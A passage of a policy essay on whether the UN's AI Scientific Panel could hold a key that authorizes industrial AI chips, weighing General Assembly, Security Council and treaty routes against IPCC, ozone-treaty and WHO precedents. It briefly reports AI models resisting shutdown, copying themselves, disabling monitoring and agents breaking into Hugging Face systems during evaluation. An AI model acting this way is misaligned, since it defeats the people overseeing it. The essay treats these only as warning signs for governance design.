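The committee suggested that an agency might set safety standards, monitor systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Holding an authorization key would go beyond all of these. Emergency coordination is the closest, but a key holder can stop the chips itself instead of asking others to act.

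The committee envisaged smaller roles for the two bodies it was proposing. The Panel could commission research on when an agency might become necessary, and the Dialogue could in time become a forum where states shared information about serious AI incidents. The committee expected any enforcement to come from a separate institution. This counts against the view that the bodies could be given the power to sign, but not decisively, because the committee also accepted that AI might eventually require "more resources and more authority" than it was proposing.

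It doubted the comparison with nuclear energy, partly because AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, will probably not be expensive to build or hard to hide. This objection applies less to compute authorization, which acts on industrial chips from a small number of very costly factories rather than on software that anyone can copy.

Some proposals for an agency would give it no enforcement powers and leave enforcement to its member states. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation met international standards. Participating states would use their trade laws to enforce its decisions, refusing to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also deny those countries specialised chips.

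### Holding a key and making chips obey it

The same division of labour applies to Buterin's scheme. Anyone can generate a pair of cryptographic keys in seconds. The Assembly could tell the Panel next month to generate a pair, store the secret key securely and publish a signature every week, but missing a week would have no effect because no chips would be checking for the signature. The signature would matter only once manufacturers had installed the trusted component, either by choice or because governments required it.

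A body has the power to hold a key if it may lawfully decide whether to sign and has the staff and money to do so. Making the key effective requires the power to compel states to mandate the component, stop companies in their territory from bypassing it, and admit inspectors. Nighat Dad, a digital-rights lawyer who has served on a UN expert body on AI, made a similar point when she told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies, and the states where they are based, can slow AI development.

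The two powers need not be granted together, which helps the case for expanding the bodies' role. The Panel could spend a year practising with signatures that nothing depended on, and governments could see whether it signed on time and kept its key safe before they connected any chips.

| Legal route | Could it let the Panel hold a key? | Could it oblige states to install the chips? | Who could block it? | Who could undo it? |
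|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Yes | No, it could only recommend this | Half of the states voting, or just over a third on an important question | A later Assembly vote |
| Security Council decision | Yes, with the Assembly's cooperation | Yes, for all member states | Any permanent member, or any seven members | The Council, unless a permanent member vetoed the change |
| Treaty | Yes, if the Assembly let the Panel accept the role | Yes, but only for states that joined | Any state whose chips or factories the scheme could not do without | The parties together, or one party for itself by withdrawing |

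### A new resolution of the General Assembly

Under Article 22 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may create whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary for its functions, and it can also change their mandates. A new resolution could delete the word "non-prescriptive", lift the restriction to non-military AI, set a voting rule, provide permanent staff and instruct the Panel to keep a key. The Assembly could pay for this from the UN's regular budget, to which member states have a legal duty to contribute. No state has a veto. Decisions on ordinary questions require a majority of the states voting, and decisions on important questions require two-thirds. Abstentions do not count.

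The difficulty lies in Articles 10 to 14, which set out the Assembly's powers beyond the UN's internal affairs. The Assembly may discuss almost anything, commission studies and recommend measures to governments, including principles for disarmament, but it cannot order governments to act. Article 11 also requires it to refer questions that need "action" to the Security Council. In 1962 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted "action" as coercive action, which left the Assembly free to organise peacekeeping with the host country's consent. The Assembly had sent a force to Egypt on that basis in 1956, and the force left in 1967 when Egypt withdrew its consent. A key that the Assembly created would also depend on governments' continued consent.

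A sceptic might also say that the Assembly cannot give the Panel a decision-making power that the Assembly itself lacks. The Court considered a related argument in its 1954 advisory opinion on *Effect of Awards*. A tribunal that the Assembly had set up for disputes between the UN and its staff had awarded compensation to eleven employees whose contracts the Secretary-General had ended. The United States objected to paying, and the Assembly asked the Court whether it could refuse. The Court said it could not. It reasoned that the Assembly had no judicial functions to delegate, and had instead used its power to regulate staff relations to create an independent court whose judgements it had to respect.

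By analogy, the Assembly could promise in the Panel's terms not to overrule a particular refusal to sign, and that promise would have some legal weight. The protection might not last through a long pause, because the Assembly could still rewrite the terms or abolish the Panel, and would have one to two years to do so. The opinion also does not extend the Assembly's power over governments, because the tribunal's awards bound the UN as an employer and did not dictate what any state did in its own territory.

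The Assembly has also created working institutions when the Security Council was deadlocked. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to refer the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a mechanism that collects evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares files for prosecutors. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers, but the mechanism began work anyway. It cannot indict or try anyone, and it could not work inside Syria until the Assad government fell in December 2024. The case is good evidence that the Assembly can establish independent investigators over a permanent member's objection, but poor evidence that it could give them the power to issue commands.

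Recommendations sometimes change what states do. In 1991 the Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by the end of 1992. The main fishing nations largely complied, partly because the United States threatened trade sanctions against those that did not. A recommendation to put the trusted component in every industrial AI chip could succeed in a similar way, provided that a country with a large market or control over the chip supply was prepared to enforce it.

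### A binding decision of the Security Council

The Security Council could oblige states to install the chips. If it determines under Article 39 that a situation threatens international peace, it can order economic and other non-military measures under Article 41, and Article 25 requires every member state to carry them out. It used these powers in 2004 to pass Resolution 1540, which requires all states to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A comparable resolution on AI could require governments to mandate the component in their factories and admit inspectors to their data centres. The Council already treats AI as a security matter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief it in September 2026.

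The Security Council could ask the Panel to hold a key, as it asked the IAEA in 1991 to inspect Iraq's nuclear programme. Since the Panel belongs to the General Assembly, the Assembly would first have to remove the restrictions in Resolution 79/325. The Council might find it simpler to create its own signer, as it created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, in which case neither AI body would gain the power to sign.

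The veto is the main obstacle. In the straw poll of 30 November, 11 votes out of 15 were not enough to settle who should run the UN Secretariat. To grant the power to sign, the permanent members would have to let a body that none of them controlled switch off their AI compute, including their armed forces' chips. They could agree more easily on a resolution that exempted the armed forces, but that resolution would not treat everyone equally.

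If a resolution did pass, the veto would affect how long the signing body lasted. Any permanent member could veto the abolition of a body with no end date, which would help it withstand pressure during a long pause. If the resolution set an end date, one permanent member could close the body by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did in March 2024 to the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea.

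The Council would also have to stay out of the weekly decision. With a single veto, any permanent member could stop the world's industrial AI chips if each signature needed Council approval, or keep them running through an emergency if each refusal did.

### A treaty that names the signer

States could instead negotiate a treaty that required its parties to install the component and named the Panel as one of the three signers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set a precedent when it assigned verification to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957. The IAEA's statute already allowed it to take on such work when states asked. Resolution 79/325 has no similar provision, so the Assembly would have to authorise the Panel to accept the role. The Assembly would also have to lift the non-military limit if the treaty covered military chips.

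The UN drug treaties show that states can give a UN body the power to make decisions that bind them. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, the World Health Organization evaluates a substance and recommends how strictly to control it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, then votes, and the treaty's parties must apply the result. A General Assembly resolution could not have given the Commission that power over states. But the drafters gave the vote to governments and had scientists only evaluate, so the precedent supports giving the power to sign to a Dialogue with a proper voting structure at least as much as to the Panel.

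A treaty could also set the details that a working scheme needs, such as the technical standard for the component, the procedure for replacing a lost key, inspections and penalties. But it would bind only the states that joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Negotiators can try to prevent such gaps by requiring all the important states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, but then any one of them can delay it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

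Compute authorization might need fewer parties, since only a few countries make advanced AI chips. Even without a treaty, they could pass matching laws requiring their manufacturers to build in the Panel's public key. This is probably the quickest way to give a signature practical effect, and also the easiest to reverse, since each parliament could repeal its own law. But it would weaken the argument for a UN signer, because a handful of governments would decide whether the key worked, and most of the countries whose participation makes the Dialogue legitimate would have no say.

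### Whether the result would be the same body

The Panel would work very differently if it held a key, but it could keep its name, 40 seats, geographical balance and appointment by the Assembly.

Organisations have survived large changes before. In the 1960s the IAEA inspected only some nuclear facilities. Its inspections expanded greatly once the Non-Proliferation Treaty required most of its parties to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Nobody thought of it as a different agency, though its founders had made such safeguards one of its tasks from the start. In trade, governments created a new body instead. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which operated from 1948 with a small secretariat, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments wanted rulings that the loser could not block, they founded the World Trade Organization in 1995 and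 moved the old agreement and its staff into it.

The Panel's position is closer to that of the trade agreement. Its founders barred it from being prescriptive, so a signing role would reverse its terms rather than extend them. Governments could keep the name, but they could not count on keeping the support the Panel won as an adviser. Its members joined to assess research, and their terms run until early 2029, well past the review. If the Assembly changed the mandate in 2027, some members might resign rather than share responsibility for the world's AI compute, and the Assembly would lose part of the benefit of starting with an existing body.

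The Dialogue would need to change even more before it could sign anything. It could more easily become a place where governments negotiate. Governments are already asked to agree on a text in the consultations on common understandings, and at a later Dialogue they could draft the treaty that creates a signer, without the Dialogue itself holding a key.

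## The view that the Panel should supply evidence while others hold the keys

The Panel could support compute authorization without holding a key. It would report whether agreed danger signs had appeared, such as a model that resists being shut down, and a separate body would decide whether to keep signing authorizations. That body might be a new agency, a conference of treaty members or a single official. The Panel would keep its advisory role, which gives it some protection from the political pressure that worries Bengio.

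Resolution 79/325 leaves room for much of this arrangement. The Panel may report whether a danger sign is present, even though its reports must be non-prescriptive, because that is a question of fact. However, the UN General Assembly let the Panel decide when to issue thematic briefs, so a key holder that needed a finding within days could request one but not require it.

United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. For almost four decades, the IPCC has supplied evidence for decisions it has no power to make.

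### What the IPCC does and what it leaves to governments

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the IPCC in 1988. An earlier, small group of scientists had advised on greenhouse gases but lacked the resources to cover a growing field. According to doc.surf's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the Reagan administration also feared that independent scientists would have too much influence. The founders therefore made the new body intergovernmental.

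The IPCC's member governments meet in a plenary. Scientists write the chapters, but governments elect the scientists who lead the work, approve the outline of each report, review drafts and approve the main messages, according to the Center for Global Development's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*. The reasoning is that those who will have to act on the findings should help produce them. A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years.

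Governments have the most influence over the summary for policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists read. Delegates go through it line by line with the authors and must reach consensus on the wording. The authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but governments can take material out. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the longer report.

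The IPCC cannot cap emissions, inspect a power station or penalise a country. It published its first assessment in 1990, and that December the General Assembly set up a separate committee of governments to negotiate a climate treaty. Governments adopted the framework convention in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding targets, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 required its parties to submit national plans. None of these steps gave the IPCC operational power.

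This history is good evidence that assessment can stay separate from decision-making for a long time. But governments accepted the findings and still acted slowly, and the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions have grown by more than half since 1990. Compute authorization would remove one cause of delay, since a key holder could respond to a warning without negotiating a new treaty. Governments would still have to set up the scheme beforehand, based on evidence about a danger that had not yet arrived.

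### How the Panel differs from the IPCC

Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) compares the Panel with the IPCC and with a similar body for biodiversity, whose assessments take about three years. Oweke thinks such bodies need enough government involvement to be politically legitimate, but not so much that it damages their scientific credibility.

| Feature | IPCC | The Panel | Consequence for a warning role |
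|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | A cycle of six to seven years | One report a year, and briefs at any time | Faster warnings, with less time to check them |
| Plenary of governments | Yes | None | Governments cannot hold up the work, but have no stake in it |
| Approval of the text | Governments approve summaries line by line | No government approval | Unwelcome findings survive, but governments can disown them |
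| Rules of procedure | The plenary sets them | The Panel's own leaders have to write them | Freedom to create an urgent procedure, which no government has endorsed |
| Leadership | Governments elect it | Members elect it | Governments cannot choose a cautious chair |

The lack of a plenary helps most with speed. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that by April 2026, IPCC member governments had failed at five successive sessions to agree when to publish the next main reports. Some wanted them in 2028, in time for a UN stocktake of climate action. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those asking for more time, arguing that developing countries needed it to review and approve the drafts (Carbon Brief's *IPCC*). A former IPCC author saw a "clear tactic" to reduce the science's influence on decisions. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, reportedly complained that delegates had been debating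 "pronouns and footnotes" while a hurricane crossed the Caribbean (Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history*).

A similar dispute over an AI warning could outlast the danger. The Panel can avoid such a dispute because its briefs don't need government approval. But Oweke points out that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, whereas the long climate and biodiversity assessment cycles leave time for extensive review. An error that would ordinarily embarrass the Panel could idle the world's data centres if a key holder relied on it, so an urgent finding would need to come with a clear account of who had checked it and how.

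The Panel also has to write its own procedures. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left two Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs to do work that a plenary would normally do. They could create an emergency procedure, for instance one in which a working group drafts a finding in two days and all 40 members then have a day to object. But a government that stood to lose most of its AI compute would attack the procedure as well as the finding, and could truthfully say that it had never agreed to either.

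The main drawback of the Panel's design is that governments do not approve the text of its reports. Geden et al. (2025) observe that negotiators in the UN climate talks usually do not question the view of climate change in the approved IPCC summaries. Their own governments have already accepted the text. Such approval would be most valuable to the Panel when a key holder was trying to justify a refusal.

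Approval does not guarantee support either. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal for the climate talks to "welcome" the report. Still, the four governments had more trouble disputing the summary, because their delegates had accepted every line of it.

Oweke, who had represented the developing countries' bloc, writes that during the negotiations over the Panel these countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give it administrative guidance. He says the richer countries "fervently opposed" any such link. The richer countries won, so the developing countries, whose support is supposed to make a UN body legitimate, may be the ones with a grievance about the Panel's distance from governments.

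The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, recommended separating the two tasks that the Panel now combines. The UN would produce broad reports over several years with deep government involvement, and a different international body would publish a narrow annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The UN chose something close to such a process. If Carnegie was right, the Panel is a poor compromise, slower and broader than a specialist risk team but without the governmental backing of the IPCC.

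### Expert panels and binding votes under the Montreal Protocol

Expert advice leads to binding decisions more directly under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) than in the climate system. The treaty's parties must reassess their controls at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, choose the panels' members and decide what they study. The panels have a year to report. On the basis of the assessment, the parties can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers.

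Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so either group can block it. If 150 developing countries and 48 others vote, for example, an adjustment needs 132 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and at least 25 from the others.

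The original rule favoured heavy users because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Governments replaced that test with majorities in both groups in the London Amendment of 1990, whose text UNEP publishes. A treaty on AI compute would face the same choice. A rule weighted by compute would let the few countries with the most data centres block any change. Under a double majority, those countries would need allies among the other states with large data centres to block a change, and states without large data centres could also block it as a group.

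The system has produced large changes. The 1987 text required parties to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which deplete ozone, by the end of the century. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end production in industrialised countries by 1996. But industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals over several years, while a data centre that lost its compute within a week would have no substitute. Governments' willingness to vote for strict ozone limits is therefore weak evidence that they would vote for a pause in AI.

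The procedure is also too slow for a weekly decision. Parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice of the decision. The changes that the parties adopted in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Counting from the proposal, the process took well over a year, in which time a weekly schedule would require more than 60 signatures.

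A treaty conference could instead use such votes to set the rules under which somebody else signs. Governments would agree on a list of danger signs, the Panel would report on them, and a small secretariat would sign every week unless the conditions for refusal were met. Governments could vote to adjust the list when it went out of date, based on the Panel's assessment. They would probably need a formal amendment, which each state has to ratify, to add a kind of hardware the treaty did not cover. The ozone treaty likewise requires an amendment to control a new chemical.

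The Montreal Protocol's exemptions come closest to Buterin's scheme, in which chips would stop by default and continue only with permission. Once the limit on CFCs reached zero, nobody could produce them unless the parties agreed that a use was essential. For years the parties allowed some production for asthma inhalers, after a technical panel had reviewed the requests. They could permit a particular use and quantity, but a signature that works on every chip would not let a key holder stop AI laboratories without also stopping hospitals.

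The ozone experts also have better information, because parties must report every year how much of each controlled chemical they produce, import and export. To do comparable work, the Panel would need a compute treaty that required governments to collect reports from AI developers on how many chips they run and on any dangerous behaviour their models show in tests.

### Advice and decision in a health emergency

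The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure that works within days. Its legal basis is the International Health Regulations, which Völkerrechtsblog's *Ebola and International Health Regulations* describes as the only legally binding instrument focused on the international spread of infectious disease. Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the changes.

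A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak that may be a public health emergency of international concern, meaning one that calls for an international response. If the WHO's Director-General thinks it is one, he consults the affected country. If they agree, he asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what measures to recommend. If they don't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The Director-General makes the final decision in either case.

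The Director-General chooses the committee from a standing list of experts, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected country. That country may present its case but cannot ask for a postponement to do so. The Director-General has to publish the committee's views along with his decision, so outsiders can see whether he followed them. Meetings have taken place by video since Covid, according to a WHO presentation (2023).

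Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the current Director-General, has used this freedom in different ways. In January 2020 the committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and he waited a week, until it met again and agreed, before declaring an emergency. In July 2022 the committee on mpox "did not reach a consensus", according to WHO (2022), and he declared an emergency two days later anyway. On 17 May 2026 he declared one over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before the committee had met, which no Director-General had done before. His reasons included almost 600 suspected cases, fighting in the affected area and the lack of any approved vaccine or treatment, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

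In the 2022 and 2026 decisions, separating advice from decision let the decision-maker act while the experts disagreed or before they had met, and let the experts disagree openly without blocking action. But the delay in 2020 shows how much this arrangement depends on one person's judgement.

In a signing scheme based on this model, an official would sign every week, and the Panel or an emergency group of its members would take the committee's place. The experts would not have to meet every week. The Ebola committee held its second meeting on 18 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). WHO (2026) updated its recommendations after another meeting in November.

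The Regulations also offer a model for ending a pause. The Director-General's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless he extends them, and they cannot continue beyond the second annual meeting of the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, after the emergency began. That allows one to two years, depending on the month the emergency began, which is about the length of Buterin's soft pause. A similar rule could require an AI official who refused to sign to seek fresh advice every three months and either renew the refusal or start signing again. A pause of one to two years would need three to seven renewals. Governments might accept this more readily than a refusal with no end date, though each renewal would also give them a chance to press for a restart.

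The comparison does not hold for what happens after the decision. Villarreal (2022) notes that the Director-General's emergency powers do not necessarily create legal obligations for states. On 22 May 2026 Tedros advised countries without Ebola cases against refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola*, 2026). The United States, which had left the WHO that January, was already refusing entry to certain non-citizens who had recently been in those countries, under an order dated 18 May (CDC, *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*, 2026). The Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports that the United States extended the ban to permanent residents on the same day as the WHO's advice.

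A government can ignore a recommendation about travellers, but it cannot run a chip without the required signature. An AI official who could withhold that signature would be far more effective than the Director-General, and far more threatening. Governments probably tolerate the Panel's reports, and one person's power to declare health emergencies, partly because they can ignore both the reports and the declarations.

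### Who sets the threshold for a warning

A critic could argue that if the key holder refuses to sign whenever the Panel reports danger, this division of labour only moves control of the chips from the key holder to the people who define "danger".

The IPCC's influence partly supports the critic. Geden and colleagues cite research that calls the IPCC's practices "de facto governance" because they shape what scientists study and which policies look legitimate, even though the IPCC is neutral in principle. A Panel that chose which AI behaviours to track would have similar influence, since key holders would be unlikely to stop any chips over a danger it did not track.

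But someone other than the scientists can choose the threshold. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the word. The IPCC described the likely effects of different amounts of warming, and governments made the political decision about how much harm to accept. Most recently, in the Paris Agreement, they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

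The health rules divide the work in a similar way. Governments defined a "pandemic emergency", the highest level of alert. The disease must have spread widely across countries, exceeded the capacity of their health systems and caused substantial disruption, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must require rapid international action. The WHO resolution that adopted the definition also asks for regular consultation with member states on how to assess risk. But "high risk" and "substantial" leave a lot to judgement. Tedros decided that the Ebola outbreak did not meet the definition, and another Director-General could have interpreted it differently.

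Definitions for AI would probably leave even more to judgement, because researchers have less experience of the danger. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) points out that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, lists about 1,600 risks. It recommends a method that the Panel can repeat from year to year. A threshold needs a repeatable method, because otherwise a change in the test could look like a change in the danger. Governments would also need to pick a short list of observable signs, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or disabling its monitoring, and decide how much evidence of each is enough.

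The Panel's power depends mostly on what its findings oblige the key holder to do. Suppose the key holder must refuse to sign once the Panel puts the chance of losing control of a system above 10 percent. A few members could then stop the world's industrial AI chips by raising their estimates from 9 to 11 percent. The critic would be right about such a scheme, and the members would face nearly the same pressure as if they held the key. If the key holder were free to ignore the Panel, the members would be safer from that pressure, but their warnings might achieve as little as many climate warnings have.

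A better rule would make a warning hard to ignore but not decisive. The key holder might have to meet within 48 hours of a finding and publish its reasons if it kept signing. It should also be free to refuse to sign without a finding, since the Panel might be slow or lack access to the evidence. Tedros, for example, acted before his committee met. The Panel would still have a great deal of influence, but the key holder would have to answer for the decision.

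The critic's argument is harder to answer if all three key holders depend on the Panel, because they would then miss any danger the Panel missed. A false alarm from the Panel would also mislead all three, and the two that might have argued for a restart would have no separate evidence.

The key holders therefore need other sources of evidence. The annual assessment that Carnegie wanted to keep separate from the UN already exists as the International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on the risks of the most capable systems. But Bengio has chaired that report and also co-chairs the Panel, so at least one key holder would need advisers from outside both.

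## Who chooses the Panel's members and how independent they are

Governments and companies would have reasons to influence the Panel whether it held a key or only advised the key holders. Its protection from that influence depends on how the UN selects its members and handles their conflicts of interest, including those from their jobs and funding.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN says it invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. The work is unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN organisations then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is part of the Secretariat.

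Guterres chose 40 names and sent them to the General Assembly, which appointed all of them to three-year terms on 12 February 2026. The Assembly voted once on the whole list, so a delegation could not vote against one person alone. Ukraine abstained, and its representative said that the expert nominated by Russia helped manage a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest.

Under Resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. He also had to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominated, but did not have to pick any of them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Negotiators added the nationality limit and the bar on UN staff in the third revision of the text, according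 to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. That revision also made disclosing conflicts of interest mandatory.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the UN General Assembly text doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, assign anyone to review them, or bar members with a conflict of interest from discussions.

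The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Most members are academics, in fields ranging from machine learning to children's rights and space radiation. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Ressa, a Filipina, as Co-Chairs, because the resolution requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

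### Whose influence governments feared

Developing countries wanted more say in nominating the experts, as well as the loose link for administrative guidance that the richer countries refused. By contrast, Oweke recalls wide agreement that the Panel needed protection from the influence of technology companies, since industry pays for much of AI research and steers it towards commercial uses.

Governments also distrusted parts of the UN. Oweke describes UN organisations competing for mandates and for shrinking donor money, and sometimes giving governments self-serving advice about the rules. Governments therefore did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Panel's secretariat alone, and asked for support from across the UN system.

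The outcome was a compromise. Guterres announced in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and that the digital office, the ITU and UNESCO supply the staff. These organisations had also reviewed the applicants. The UN says the secretariat provides support when the Panel asks for it and does not direct the scientific work. That may be enough for a panel that writes reports, but in a body that signs compute authorizations, the people who arranged the votes, circulated the evidence and kept the secret key would have much more practical influence.

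Funders could also influence the Panel. The resolution provides for secretariat support only "within existing resources" and encourages governments, foundations and the private sector to make voluntary contributions, provided that these are made public. An AI company could therefore legally help fund the Panel. In June 2026, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings, which he considered vital to the work. During a long pause, funders could easily put pressure on a key holder that had to make such requests.

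### Members who work for AI companies

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that governments can shield the Panel from the industry given these ties, and notes that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

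The limit on affiliations caps the number of members from any one company but not from the industry as a whole, so 20 companies could supply two members each. Several other members have founded smaller businesses. Román Orús, for example, co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded the African AI company Lelapa AI.

There is a good argument for having such people on an advisory panel, because companies build the most advanced systems and know things about them that outsiders do not. Narrowing that gap was one of the reasons for creating the Panel. Four members out of 40 cannot dictate a report, and the other members know where they work.

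The European Union (2025) nevertheless chose a stricter standard for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. Experts on that panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which would rule out the four company employees and probably some of the founders. The EU panel must also adopt rules of procedure, including voting rules, and review them at least every two years. It advises regulators and can alert them to risks but cannot switch anything off, so it would be odd to hold a body with a signing key to a lower standard.

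Conflict-of-interest policies often require members to recuse themselves, or step aside, when a decision affects their employer or investments. Recusal suits a medicines committee that considers one company's drug at a time. It would not work for Buterin's scheme, because every signature would cover every industrial chip. A Microsoft employee would have a conflict every week and would never vote. Governments would have to choose between barring such people from membership and letting them vote on whether their employers' data centres may run.

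### The criticism and the Panel's answers

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that readers could not check whether the Panel was independent. The report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It omits the amounts, any conditions, and the members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. They are unlikely to be hostile to the Panel, since Dignum served on the UN committee that proposed it.

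They also object to the report's use of evidence. The report warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on those developers' results when it describes what AI can do. It also gives the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the best-known members research, without explaining how the Panel ranked its topics. Ressa had told the General Assembly in June that the Panel relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. That was a reasonable source for experts who had about six weeks to write, but relying on it gave one member's earlier work an advantage over other sources.

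Other critics think the Panel is too favourable to the AI industry. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with older ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention humans. Salvaggio blames this on Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that warnings about very powerful AI serve as free advertising for companies. The Manushya Foundation (2026), a campaign group, accuses the Panel's report of retreating into "market-friendly remedies" after documenting the wealth and power the industry has accumulated.

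A panel criticised for both alarmism and softness could be guilty of both, so the opposing criticisms do not show that it is about right. Its choice of topics would matter more if it signed authorizations than it does in a report. Members who looked for danger mainly in the behaviour of AI systems might refuse to sign after a model escaped its test environment, but keep signing while a company did something terrible with a model that followed instructions.

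The most direct challenge to the Panel's independence came in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Four days earlier, the Panel had published its first thematic brief, about AI agents that, while OpenAI was evaluating them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could keep control of more capable agents.

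The brief is evidence against the idea that such ties lead to lenient treatment, but it does not show how the members would behave if they held a key and OpenAI had far more to lose.

The Co-Chairs had already answered some of these concerns in June, when the European Union asked how the Panel managed conflicts and kept members' employers out of its discussions. According to the UN Transcripts record, Ressa replied that members update their disclosures continually, that the Panel has confidentiality arrangements, and that it strictly limits who can attend meetings or see documents. She called outside interest in the work healthy and distinguished it from interference. She said that members who suspect undue influence raise it with the group, and that anyone may challenge a passage or register dissent. Bengio has argued, including at a United Nations press conference on 1 July, that the Panel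 protects its evidence by leaving values and policy to others.

These are sensible precautions against leaks and lobbying, but neither Co-Chair mentioned recusal or any outside check on the disclosures. Keeping drafts confidential prevents Microsoft from reading them, but it also means the public can't find out whether a Microsoft employee changed one.

Tucker and colleagues describe how other bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its members' declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with recusal rules. They also want government funding pooled, so that nobody can link a donor to a particular output,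 and the scientific work kept separate from the secretariat.

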